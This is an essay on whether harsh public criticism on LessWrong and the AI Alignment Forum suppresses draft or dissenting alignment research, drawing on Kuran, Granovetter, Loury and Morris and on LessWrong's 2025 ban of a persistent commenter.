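# Whether public criticism in AI safety research suppresses unfinished or dissenting ideas

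## How alignment research is criticised in public

AI alignment research studies how to build highly capable AI systems whose goals and behaviour stay compatible with human values, even in unfamiliar conditions or when someone tries to make them misbehave. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats it as a core part of AI safety, which also includes company procedures, standards and regulation. Much of the research first appears on two public forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where strangers can question it and many readers expect the author to answer.

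A critique norm is a shared expectation about how openly and forcefully people may criticise work, and what reply they can expect from its author. A demanding norm may lead to filtering, which stops or corrects weak work, but it may also lead to silencing, which holds back work or views worth hearing. Both can happen on the same forum at the same time, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

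### Why the research appears on forums

Alignment researchers were writing for each other online well before universities took an interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. According to LessWrong's FAQ, Yudkowsky's essays there attracted many readers who cared about AI safety, and the two communities have overlapped ever since. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

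The team behind LessWrong built the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. The founders wanted public criticism there to serve the purpose of a journal's peer review. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

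Speed still matters to researchers who post their work online. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger collected less flattering reasons for not publishing academically, and fear of academic reviewers was not among them. Researchers outside universities said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

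It is hard to say how much of the field's work is on the forums, because people who count the literature tend to count papers. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey, warned that a considerable amount of interesting research never appeared in peer-reviewed outlets. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and listed the absence of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation.

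### What happens to a post

Anyone can open a LessWrong account. Moderators review new users' first posts or comments and may reject them. Rejected material goes to a separate public section. The moderators also review every new post and decide whether it belongs on the front page. Front-page posts should be broadly relevant, of lasting interest, and written to explain rather than persuade. The rest become "personal blogposts", which can cover any subject, including divisive ones, but do not appear on the homepage unless a visitor changes a setting.

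LessWrong readers upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, and the total is a post's karma. Users also accumulate karma from everything they write, and the votes of high-karma users count for more. The homepage ranks posts by karma and recency, so a post that early readers dislike soon drops out of view. The site also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users may write. A downvote doesn't show whether the reader found the argument bad or merely disliked the conclusion. In 2022 LessWrong began to separate the two by adding an agree/disagree vote to comments, but posts still had a single score.

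Any account holder can comment. The FAQ asks commenters to explain rather than persuade and to be curious about people they disagree with. One user complained beneath it that most readers look only at the top-scoring comments, and that early comments keep collecting votes while good late ones go unnoticed. If so, an author who wants to answer a damaging comment has reason to do so quickly. Users have argued over whether custom requires authors to answer at all, most visibly in the dispute around LessWrong's ban of a persistent critic.

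Authors can moderate comments on their personal blogposts once they have 50 karma, and on their front-page posts once they have 2,000. They can delete a comment or a whole thread, and can ban a user from one post or from all of the author's posts. A newcomer whose first post reaches the front page has none of these powers. Authors must declare a moderation style before they moderate, and the harshest, "Reign of Terror", covers deleting anything the author judges annoying or counterproductive. These powers could protect someone with a half-worked idea from persistent questioning, but an author could also use them to remove a critic who is right.

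The EA Forum works similarly. Users don't need karma to post, comment or vote, and the site has copied LessWrong's system of letting authors moderate their own posts.

The Alignment Forum is much more selective than LessWrong. Only approved members can post directly, and Transformer reports that a candidate must first gain "significant trust" from existing members. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. The site suggests that candidates write a lot of good alignment content and post it on LessWrong, so a researcher who avoids LessWrong because of the comments also gives up the usual way into the Alignment Forum. Members can't avoid the public either, because the software copies every Alignment Forum post to LessWrong.

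Opinions differ on how good the resulting criticism is. Transformer credits both sites with quick, detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. But in *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong discussion about setting up a formal review process, one commenter predicted, without much confidence, that reviews by forum users would engage poorly with the details of papers. The commenter's reasons were that existing comments already did so and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning. If this one person's impression is accurate, the forums may burden authors with criticism without doing much of the filtering that would justify that burden.

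Formal papers do not set a high standard of outside checking either. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to make a system fail) of its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to about 28%.

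### What outside researchers found

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began studying AI safety in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It traces how this community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

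At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Ahmed argued that the forums record the community's collective knowledge at impressive speed, according to Valenzuela and Harding (2024) in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. The Alignment Forum stands in for a journal by limiting contributions to people whom its moderators judge to be experts. Unlike a journal editor, who accepts or rejects papers, the moderators admit people, whose reputations then carry over from one post to the next. Ahmed also reported that alignment researchers lack consensus on how to measure progress. Without an agreed test of whether an idea is good, the standing of its author and critics is likely to count for more.

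The workshop's participants saw a danger in how similar the community's members are. Valenzuela and Harding describe the community as remarkably well organised, which they attribute partly to shared ethical commitments and similar educations, but warn that this homogeneity may exclude outsiders from the conversation. Ahmed's own remarks are more mixed. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." These people evidently disagreed with some of the ideas and stayed, but they were talking to an outside researcher, so their remarks don't show what they would have posted under their own names.

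Ahmed and colleagues, who write as critics of the AI safety community's influence, studied how the community maintains itself. Their study is good evidence that trust and reputation govern who gets heard on the Alignment Forum, but they did not count how many people stay silent as a result or how many ideas members keep to themselves.

The field has grown a lot since then. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments. Peer-reviewed work is now plentiful. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of them at machine learning and language-processing venues. More than a third are about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Almost all the papers rely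 on automated metrics, and they hardly mention the catastrophic risks that motivate much of the field's public case.

That count did not include forums. Still, the pattern suggests that researchers present measurable experiments at conferences and make their more speculative arguments about catastrophe in blog posts and forum threads. If so, the work most exposed to public criticism is also the hardest to test.

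### Unfinished ideas and unwelcome views

A norm of demanding criticism might suppress early-stage ideas, such as conjectures, drafts and partial results that their authors do not yet claim are established. An author may hold back an idea even if nobody objects to it, because many readers will ask for definitions, examples and evidence that the author does not have, and answering them will take up the time meant for testing the idea. Navaie, who wants every alignment claim scrutinised as though it were false, concedes that demanding extreme proof might deter exploratory research, and calls for empirical study of the question.

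People may withhold a dissenting idea even when their argument for it is finished, because they expect others to think worse of them for it. In alignment research, those others may include their funders, employers and friends, since, as Transformer describes, much of the field lives and works in a few places and relies on a small circle of donors. Withholding a view for this reason is self-censorship. Some people go further and publicly express a view they do not hold, which Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. If enough people do either, members of a group may misjudge what most of the others privately think, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

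Journals do not solve the second problem. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Metcalf told Hendrix that many earlier reviewers had objected to any mention of power or had found the papers too negative about the community. This is only the editors' account, and the papers may have had other faults. But they were complete empirical studies, and according to Metcalf, reviewers disliked their message.

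Unfinished ideas and dissenting ones need different remedies. Anonymity protects a dissenter's reputation, but it does little for someone with a rough draft, who will face just as many questions under a pseudonym. A staged format, which sets separate expectations of criticism for drafts and finished work, gives people some room to share drafts but doesn't help someone whose finished opinion is unpopular. Some ideas are both unfinished and dissenting, such as a half-formed doubt about an assumption that most of the field shares, which is hard to defend as well as unwelcome.

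### Ideas that leave no record

Every attempt to judge whether the forums suppress ideas is difficult because posts that moderators reject or readers vote down leave a trace, but ideas that people never post do not.

A forum's archive cannot show whether the ideas people chose not to post were valuable. If twenty people decide against posting in one month, readers lose nothing if all twenty ideas were poor, but the loss may be serious if two would have opened a new line of research. The archive looks the same in both cases, and high average quality among the published posts would be expected in either. Critics who believe that harsh comments suppress brilliant work face the same problem, because nobody can assess work that nobody has seen.

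Researchers also leave ideas unpublished for reasons other than fear of criticism. Some are busy, and others talk only to their colleagues. Companies also hold work back. Transformer reports that from around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee said that the prospect of failing internal review affected which projects people were willing to take on. Outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher's silence comes from these causes or from fear of hostile comments.

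Researchers can partly address the problem by asking people privately what they have withheld and why. A confidential survey can compare private opinions with public ones and distinguish people who feared the work of replying from those who feared for their reputation. But it will miss people who have already left, and it relies on respondents to judge whether their unposted ideas were worth posting, which few people do well.

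Random assignment gives better evidence about causes. If organisers randomly choose which participants work anonymously, or which authors face gentler rules, then a difference in what the groups write is probably due to the rules. But such trials tend to be short and confined to one venue, so they may miss the effects of reputation, which builds up over years.

Forums also sometimes change their rules, for example by banning a prolific critic or adding a new kind of vote. Comparing posts from before and after such a change is easy, but the field is growing so fast that much else changes in the same months. A comparison with a similar forum that kept its old rules would be far more convincing. Even then, a rise in the number of posts would show little, because weak posts would become easier to publish as well as good ones. Someone has to judge the quality of the additional posts, preferably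 without knowing which rules their authors wrote under.

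## Models of why people hide their views or drafts

Economists and sociologists have built several models of when people say what they think, to explain revolutions, riots and campus politics. The models are also useful for research forums because they give different reasons why people stay silent, and so suggest different ways to get them to speak.

### Kuran's model

The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes between private and public preferences. A private preference is what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", as Kuran wrote in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. A public preference is what the person conveys to others, and preference falsification is a mismatch between the two.

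In Kuran's account, people weigh three kinds of utility, or benefit, when deciding what opinion to declare. Intrinsic utility comes from what the group decides, expressive utility from being true to one's opinion, and reputational utility from how others react to the opinion one declares. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates the choice with a scale from 0 to 100. Someone wants the group to choose 30 and would feel most honest saying 30, but would get the best reaction by saying 70. A person who cares little about reputation says 30. A person who has no hope of affecting the decision and doesn't much mind being insincere says 70. Most people probably say something in between.

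Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a stripped-down version to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. One citizen among millions can hardly affect who governs, so intrinsic utility drops out of the calculation. If x is the citizen's private preference and y the public one, the citizen picks the y that gives the highest total:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputational utility. N is the utility of integrity, which is greatest when y equals x and shrinks as the difference between them grows. Kuran then assumes two camps, a government and an opposition. The reputational reward for joining either one grows with the share of people already in it, since supporters give each other company and a sense of importance. Each citizen therefore has a tipping point, the level of expected opposition at which speaking against the government becomes the better choice. Citizens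 who dislike the government intensely have lower tipping points because they lose more utility by pretending to support it.

Each person who speaks up makes the opposition look slightly larger, which raises the reward for the next person to join. If that person was already close to speaking up, they may now do so, and this in turn encourages someone else. In one of Kuran's numerical cases, nobody opposes the government in public. If people come to expect that somewhat less than 20% will do so, too few do and the expectation falls back to zero, but if they come to expect more than 20%, the whole population ends up in opposition. In another case, a fifth of the population wants the most complete change possible, but nobody says so because the first person to speak would be alone.

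Kuran's main historical example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged the country an island of stability. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran attributes these misjudgments to Iranians having hidden their views from each other as well as from the police. Once the grievances came into the open, historians could cite almost any of them to present the revolution as inevitable.

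Kuran's model needs some adjustment to fit a research community. Rasmusen objects that people in smaller groups know their speeches and votes may well decide the outcome. Alignment research is small enough that one persuasive post could change what several people work on, so a dissenter has a reason to speak that an Iranian shopkeeper did not. Kuran also assumes, for simplicity, that nobody gains any reputation from a position between the two camps, but forum users can hedge or phrase an objection as a question. Pressure on them might therefore produce vague posts more often than silence, and counting only the people who stay silent would miss this effect.

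### Ten researchers

Granovetter (1978) had already modeled such chain reactions mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter used the example of 100 people in a square before a possible riot, but the model can also be illustrated with ten researchers.

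Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt an assumption that most of their field shares. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must dissent publicly before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 posts an objection, which prompts the researcher with threshold 1 to post one. Those two posts are enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have dissented.

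If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first researcher still objects, but nobody joins in because each of the other nine is waiting for at least two objections. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of dissenters has fallen from ten to one.

A visitor to the forum would probably conclude that the first group was in revolt and that the second was content apart from one crank. Granovetter draws the same moral from the riot, warning that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have spoken by step t. Then

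r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group it stops at one in ten, because after the first post the share of researchers with thresholds that low is still one in ten.

Real people don't follow thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with a little randomness, so that simulated people occasionally acted before their threshold was met or failed to act after it was. In groups of 100 with fixed thresholds, some cascades reached almost everyone and others stopped immediately, with a standard error of 42 percentage points. With the randomness added, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because people who acted early bridged the gaps between thresholds. In groups of ten, the standard error fell only from 27 points to 21, because a small group has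 larger gaps and fewer people who might act early.

So the ten-researcher example is a fair warning about a small team or a ten-person specialism. It is a poorer guide to a forum with thousands of users, where a few will say almost anything. In the simulation, though, everyone could see exactly how many others had joined.

Researchers usually can't see how many colleagues share their doubts, a situation that leads to pluralistic ignorance. If those who already doubt an assumption tell only their friends, others may not know that enough people agree with them to meet their threshold for speaking up. Granovetter gives the example of villagers who would adopt family planning if they knew how many neighbours already had, but the early adopters keep quiet to avoid gossip. Similarly, eight out of ten researchers might share a doubt while each guesses that only one or two do. Someone who needs three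 allies to speak up would then stay silent despite having seven. Publishing a count could get them all to speak without changing anyone's mind about the assumption.

### Why honest people might avoid true statements

Kuran assumes that groups reward people for agreeing with them. Rasmusen complained about this assumption and asked why other people should care about one's preferences at all. The economist Glenn Loury had offered an answer in his 1994 essay *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*. He argued that listeners cannot see a speaker's values, so they infer them from what the speaker is willing to say. They ask "What type of person would say such a thing?" before they ask whether it is true.

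Loury argues that in most communities, the people most loyal to the community's values are also the ones who most want to stay in good standing. Because the community shuns those who say offensive things, loyal members are more careful to avoid saying them, and someone who says one anyway is more likely to be disloyal. Loyal members who disagree with the community on a single point expect to be judged this way, so they keep quiet. That leaves the offending statement to people who really are disloyal, which makes the listeners' inference more accurate. This can happen without anyone being stupid or malicious. Loury compares the result to Gresham's law, under which bad money drives out good, because moderates keep their opinions to themselves and leave the discussion to zealots.

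Loury's examples include the 1980s campaign to make American universities sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. Some lifelong opponents of apartheid thought that sanctions would do more harm than good. But the most visible proponent of that argument was the South African government, so a university president who repeated it would have looked obstructionist to students. An alignment researcher could be in the same position if they think a standard argument for AI catastrophe is weak but know that the best-known people saying so dismiss safety work altogether. *Acceptable Discourse* combines this idea with Kuran's in a model where opinions signal a person's values and people want both esteem and authenticity.

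*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) turns Loury's argument into a formal game. An adviser speaks to a decision-maker about two separate questions, one after the other. The answer to each is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the adviser's evidence is right with probability γ, between a half and 1. With probability λ the adviser is good and wants what the decision-maker wants. Otherwise she is biased and wants him to lean towards 1 whatever the facts are. He hears her advice, acts on it, learns the true answer, and revises his trust in her before the second question.

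Because biased advisers say 1 more often than good ones, saying 1 costs trust. It does so even when it turns out to be correct. Let ν be the probability that a biased adviser says 1 when her evidence points to 0. If a good adviser always reports her evidence, then after a report of 1 that proves right, the decision-maker's trust in the adviser moves from λ to

λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν))

Suppose a decision maker is initially 80% sure that his adviser is good, her evidence is right three times in four, and a biased adviser would always say 1. If she truthfully says 1 and turns out to be right, his trust in her falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If she says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 50%. If she says 0, it rises to 100% whether or not she is right, because only a good adviser ever says 0.

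The good adviser in this game cares about the decision maker's trust only because she wants him to take her advice on the second question. Yet Morris proves that if the second question matters enough compared with the first, he learns nothing from the advice on the first. She is so tempted to say 0 that he has no reason to heed her answer.

Morris separates three effects of judging advisers by their advice. Biased advisers moderate what they say to look good, the decision-maker learns who is biased, and good advisers withhold things he would have wanted to know. The first two resemble filtering and the third is silencing. Any of them can dominate. When the current question matters more to the decision-maker than the later one, a good adviser tells the truth and suspicion of her motives does only good. Advisers withhold views to protect their reputations mostly on questions of little immediate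 consequence. Half-formed ideas about alignment rarely have immediate consequences, so a careful person would tend to withhold them to preserve later influence.

The result also depends on nobody being able to check the advice. If the adviser could later prove what her evidence had been, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. An alignment researcher with a reproducible experiment can come close to doing this, but one with a speculative argument about future systems cannot, and the forums contain many such arguments.

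An earlier draft, Morris (1997), considers an audience that worries about incompetence instead of bias, which is closer to the situation of someone with an early-stage idea. A competent scientist sees something very surprising in her laboratory. Incompetent scientists see surprising things more often because their results are noisier, so if she reports it, she may lose the attention she wants for later findings. Morris suggests that she does better to build a reputation on conservative results before revealing radical ones. The incentive to hold back arises only if the finding is very surprising. Suppose her experiments are right 90% of the time and the claim had a 5% chance of being true beforehand. By Bayes's rule, a positive result raises that chance to about 32%. Her colleagues would want to know about the increase, but she knows that if she reports the result, she has about a two-in-three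 chance of looking foolish.

Concern for reputation can lead people to voice unpopular views as well as hide them. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that in some circumstances unbiased experts take an unpopular stance to protect their reputations. A forum that admires independent thinking might encourage this, so some of the dissent there might be strategic too.

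In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, the Arrow Lecture at Stanford, Loury (2026) argued that speaking is worthwhile if the chance of persuading people is high enough to justify the risk that they will misjudge the speaker. The people most sensitive to that risk go quiet first. Listeners mistake their silence for agreement, and would-be dissenters then expect even less of a hearing. Loury insists that scholars are used to being wrong and don't much mind refutation, but fear acquiring a moral label they can't get rid of.

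### Deferring to others is not hiding

Sometimes people go along with a group because they have learned something from it. In Rasmusen's example, a supper party at a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. The guests do this because they think that person knows the food better, not because they are afraid of him or her. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch formalised the idea in 1992 as the informational cascade.

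A cascade could bury a good post. Suppose readers arrive one at a time, with no prior reason to think the post good or bad. Each forms a private impression that is right two times in three, then announces a verdict that later readers can see. The first two readers both find the post weak and say so. The third likes it, but has one favourable impression to set against two unfavourable verdicts, so reasonably puts the chance that it is good at only one in three and calls it weak too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's verdict, so even a fourth reader who likes the post faces the same evidence and calls it weak, as does everyone afterwards. The first two readers would both misjudge a good post one time in nine, so at least one good post in nine would receive a long run of negative verdicts that reflect only two independent opinions.

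Something like this could easily happen on LessWrong, where early votes affect how many people see a post. But nobody in the example is falsifying their views. The third reader would tell a researcher in private that the post is "probably weak", just as they would in public. Anonymity wouldn't change that answer, though hiding the score until people had voted might.

Fear and deference are hard to tell apart from the outside. Kuran's book discusses Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people had to match lines of equal length after the experimenter's confederates confidently gave a wrong answer. Rasmusen reports that 32% of the subjects copied the mistake. The right answer was obvious, which suggests that they were avoiding embarrassment, but a few may have begun to doubt their own eyesight. In alignment research the right answer is seldom obvious, so a junior researcher who drops an objection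 after three respected people dismiss it may be intimidated or may have sensibly concluded that those three know more.

### When is a draft worth posting?

An author posts a draft if the expected benefit exceeds the expected burden of replying to comments, and that burden can be only the time it takes. This is enough to explain why people hold back drafts, without assuming any of the above.

Suppose a researcher thinks that good comments on a draft could save her a month of wasted work, or about 160 hours, and she expects to spend six hours answering questions if she posts it. For a fairly developed idea, she puts the chance of saving that month at one in five. The expected benefit is 32 hours, so she posts the draft. For a rougher idea, she puts the chance at one in fifty. The expected benefit is then about three hours, so she keeps the draft private.

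Her calculation leaves out the benefit to other readers, who might get far more from the rough idea than she would, even though she alone has to defend it. Loury makes a similar point about candour, which mostly benefits other people while the speaker bears the risk.

Whether withholding drafts harms the field depends on which drafts people withhold. We can use an example of 100 ideas, 20 of them good, to compare two harsh critique norms with a forum where authors post everything.

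| Critique norm | Bad ideas posted | Good ideas posted | Share of posts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters nobody | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Deters 50 bad and 5 good | 30 | 15 | 33% |
| Deters 50 bad and 12 good | 30 | 8 | 21% |

The norm that deters 5 good ideas looks like a success, because a third of the remaining posts are good and readers have 45 to get through instead of 100. The norm that deters 12 removes most of the good ideas, yet the average post is still slightly better than it would be with no criticism. The average improves whenever a norm deters a smaller fraction of the good ideas than of the bad ones. Each norm here deters 50 of the 80 bad ideas, or 62.5%, so it could deter as many as 12 of the 20 good ones without lowering the average. A high average quality of posts is therefore weak evidence that criticism isn't deterring good ideas.

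Losing 12 good ideas also doesn't show by itself that a norm is bad, since weak posts waste readers' time. If the norm also prevents 50 bad posts, it does more good than harm as long as the value of a good idea is less than about four times the harm of a bad post. If only 5 good ideas are lost, that threshold rises to ten times. Ideas that open up a new line of research are surely worth more than that, but most good ideas are more modest, and nobody has measured the value of a good idea or the harm of a bad post.

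Which of the two harsh norms is more realistic depends a lot on whether authors can judge their own drafts. Authors who know that an idea is good expect to gain more from posting it and will put up with more questions, so the effort of replying screens out mainly weak work. But authors often can't tell whether an early-stage idea is good. The effort of replying then selects for people who are confident or have free time, which has little to do with whether they are right. Critics who misjudge drafts would weaken the screening further.

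Comments improve some drafts, and some authors who hold an idea back will publish a better version a year later. The example omits both possibilities because every idea in it is good or bad from the start and every deterred idea is lost. When the norm only delays an idea, the harm is less serious, but it still matters in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### What would count against the models

The models predict different responses to rule changes. If people hide their views for the reasons Kuran, Loury and Morris describe, secure anonymity should bring out opinions that nobody was expressing under their own name. If the same opinions turn up in the same proportions, reputation was probably not the obstacle. The posting-cost model predicts that authors will share more drafts if they don't have to answer comments. If they don't share more, that would be evidence against the model.

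Threshold models predict that dissent will spread after people learn how many others share it. Granovetter says these models would be useless if nearly everyone's threshold were 0% or 100%, because people would then speak or keep silent regardless of each other. By contrast, an informational cascade should break when new evidence arrives but not when a poll reveals private opinion, since the poll would only repeat what people were already saying.

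The reputational models also predict that people will stay silent more often about claims their audience associates with people it distrusts, and less often when they have hard evidence. Silence spread evenly over all subjects would suggest a more ordinary cause, such as lack of time. Loury concedes that one of his own cases fits the theory badly. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign after a speech that described, too vividly for many listeners, how ordinary Germans had seen Hitler in the 1930s. Jenninger had a long record as an opponent of Nazism and a friend of Israel, and nobody accused him of antisemitism. His audience punished him without drawing the inference about his character that, in the theory, causes the punishment. Loury suggests that some of them wanted to stop real neo-Nazis from talking the same way, which is plausible but is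 a different theory.

A more basic objection is that hidden preferences can explain both silence and criticism. If nobody on a forum criticises a popular research agenda, a believer in preference falsification can say that the critics are afraid. If twenty people suddenly criticise it, the believer can say that a hidden bandwagon has started. If only one person does, the believer can say that the others' thresholds for speaking were too high. Kuran notes that after a revolution any writer with a little imagination can find an explanation for it, and his warning also applies to explanations based on preference falsification. Reputation can also explain opposite outcomes, since Morris derives silence from it and Chen and Ishida derive outspokenness.

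The solution is to measure the hidden quantity separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so researchers can measure it by holding one. Thresholds are harder to measure. Granovetter notes that one can infer them from the order in which people acted, but calls this procedure "tautological" because it will fit any sequence of events. It tests the model only if the inferred thresholds then predict what happens elsewhere.

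Granovetter describes one such attempt by a researcher named Dozier, who had records from 23 Korean villages showing when each woman first took up family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, and then predicted how adoption would spread in the other five. The threshold model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods when the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half. Many of its predictions were then almost exactly right. Granovetter still advises caution, because nobody could have measured some of the characteristics before the period began.

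A claim that LessWrong or the Alignment Forum silences people needs independent evidence, preferably a record of users' private opinions from before the argument started.

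## LessWrong's ban of a persistent critic

On 22 August 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned the user Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz was known for asking authors for definitions and examples, and for telling them when their answers did not satisfy him. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) wrote that few people had shaped the site's culture as much as Achmiz.

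When Habryka asked people what LessWrong was like, more than half the time he heard one of two answers. Some said that it forced them to get their arguments together. Others said that they put great effort into a post, only for commenters to tear apart some minor point with an air of superiority. Both impressions often came from a comment by Achmiz. Habryka thinks both groups were right. He concluded that Achmiz's criticism had some value but did more harm than good, which is much harder to establish than that it was worthless.

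### From the first warning to the ban

A moderator first warned Achmiz around 2017, when Habryka's team was relaunching the site, that he would be banned unless he changed his manner. Achmiz answered that the tact they wanted "raises the cost of participation for me above the benefit". He carried on as before, but the moderators did not ban him. In 2018 another moderator, Ben Pace, officially warned him that he would be suspended for a month if he again drew a writer into a long exchange by demanding a lot of explanation and offering little in return. Habryka recalls no change in Achmiz's behaviour after that, while fellow moderator Raymond Arnold vaguely recalls that he stopped for a couple of years.

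In early 2023 Achmiz fell out with Duncan Sabien, one of the site's most highly rated essayists, after criticising a set of norms for rational discussion that Sabien had posted. After more argument, Sabien barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Another user then proposed the norms as a standard for the whole site, and Achmiz objected because some users in good standing could not discuss them. In April, Sabien attacked a type of commenter in *Killing Socrates* (2023) without naming anyone. Readers mentioned Achmiz by name in the comments, where he could not reply.

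In *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, Arnold (2023) suspended Said Achmiz and Duncan Sabien until they agreed to change or to accept some limit on their commenting. Both were among the users who drew the most complaints. But Arnold gave reasons for keeping Achmiz, who had built and maintained websites that help people read LessWrong and its older essays. Arnold thought that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and that he resisted intellectual fads. "Sometimes the emperor in fact really does have no clothes," Arnold wrote. The moderators eventually limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months.

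By Habryka's account, Achmiz behaved better for a few months and then relapsed. In the summer of 2025 another author barred him, and Achmiz and others called that author a coward on Achmiz's own page. The argument that followed ran to about 61,000 words. Habryka announced the ban soon afterwards, saying he had spent about a hundred hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to teach Achmiz to be a good commenter. Achmiz replied that there had been nothing to learn, that they disagreed about how to run a forum, and that he could just as well say he had spent years trying to teach Habryka.

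### How a short question becomes expensive

In Habryka's description of a typical thread, Achmiz opens with a short comment that either asks an innocent-looking question or hints that the author has done something wrong. The author writes a long answer, and Achmiz calls it insufficient or confused, or says it proves his point. The author explains further, and Achmiz treats each failure to satisfy him as confirmation. If someone asks what standard he is applying, he says he is only discussing the subject and isn't judging anybody. The author gives up, feeling that a lot of people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

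The author feels bound to stay in the discussion, while the critic can leave at any point without embarrassment. Habryka's "best guess", made without timing anyone, is that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. If he is right, a critic who spends one hour on questions gives the author five hours of work, which would be more than enough to keep the rougher draft in the earlier example about the burden of posting private. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests that take little effort to send. The burden would fall almost equally on good and bad posts, so it would do little to filter out the bad ones.

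Habryka also suspects that the voting misleads authors. Readers rarely downvote an opening question, so it usually gains karma. Fewer people vote on each further reply. About three levels down, he thinks, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users who take a strong interest in Achmiz. Unless the moderators vote, Achmiz's replies gain karma and the author's lose it, and the author concludes that the whole site has sided with Achmiz. Habryka does not look at individual votes, though, and says he isn't confident that this happens.

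Zack M. Davis (2026), a friend of Achmiz and long-standing LessWrong author, rejected almost all of this in his 18,000-word *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. He points out that questions usually take less effort than answers because checking a claim is easier than producing one, so the ratio alone is not evidence of a problem. He argues that an honest author benefits when a question exposes a mistake, and that readers can downvote useless questions. He thinks even an author who only wants status should not mind being questioned, because thorough answers often earn high karma and probing questions rarely do.

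This is a fair objection to the comparison with an attack. But an author who welcomes every question still has to find time to answer. Davis also assumes that votes reward good answers, and Habryka doubts that they do in the lower levels of a thread. The site's voting records could probably settle that part of the dispute.

These threads are hard to characterise fairly, as one of Habryka's main examples shows. In 2018 Benjamin Hoffman posted an essay about teaching that included an explanation of yeast. Achmiz quoted two seemingly conflicting passages from it and added only "Hm." He later explained that he thought adventure stories were a poor model for teaching practical skills. When Hoffman said that a reader of the essay could make cider, Achmiz cited instructions saying that naive methods turn out badly. Hoffman eventually withdrew in frustration. According to Habryka, Achmiz refused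 to do much of the thinking. But Achmiz counts more than a dozen further comments of his own, totalling almost 6,000 words, and Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time.

Habryka's charge of low effort therefore doesn't hold in this case. His worry about the burden on authors still applies, because reading and answering 6,000 words is more work for an author than dealing with a single "Hm."

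In the 2023 discussion, Sabien agreed that asking for examples is good practice but objected to a commenter who spends more than 85% of his engagement asking other people to do the work. One user replied to such complaints that authors who cannot think of an example should admit that the idea is speculative. That would take seconds, and it would suit an early-stage idea if readers accepted that answer.

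### Is there a duty to reply?

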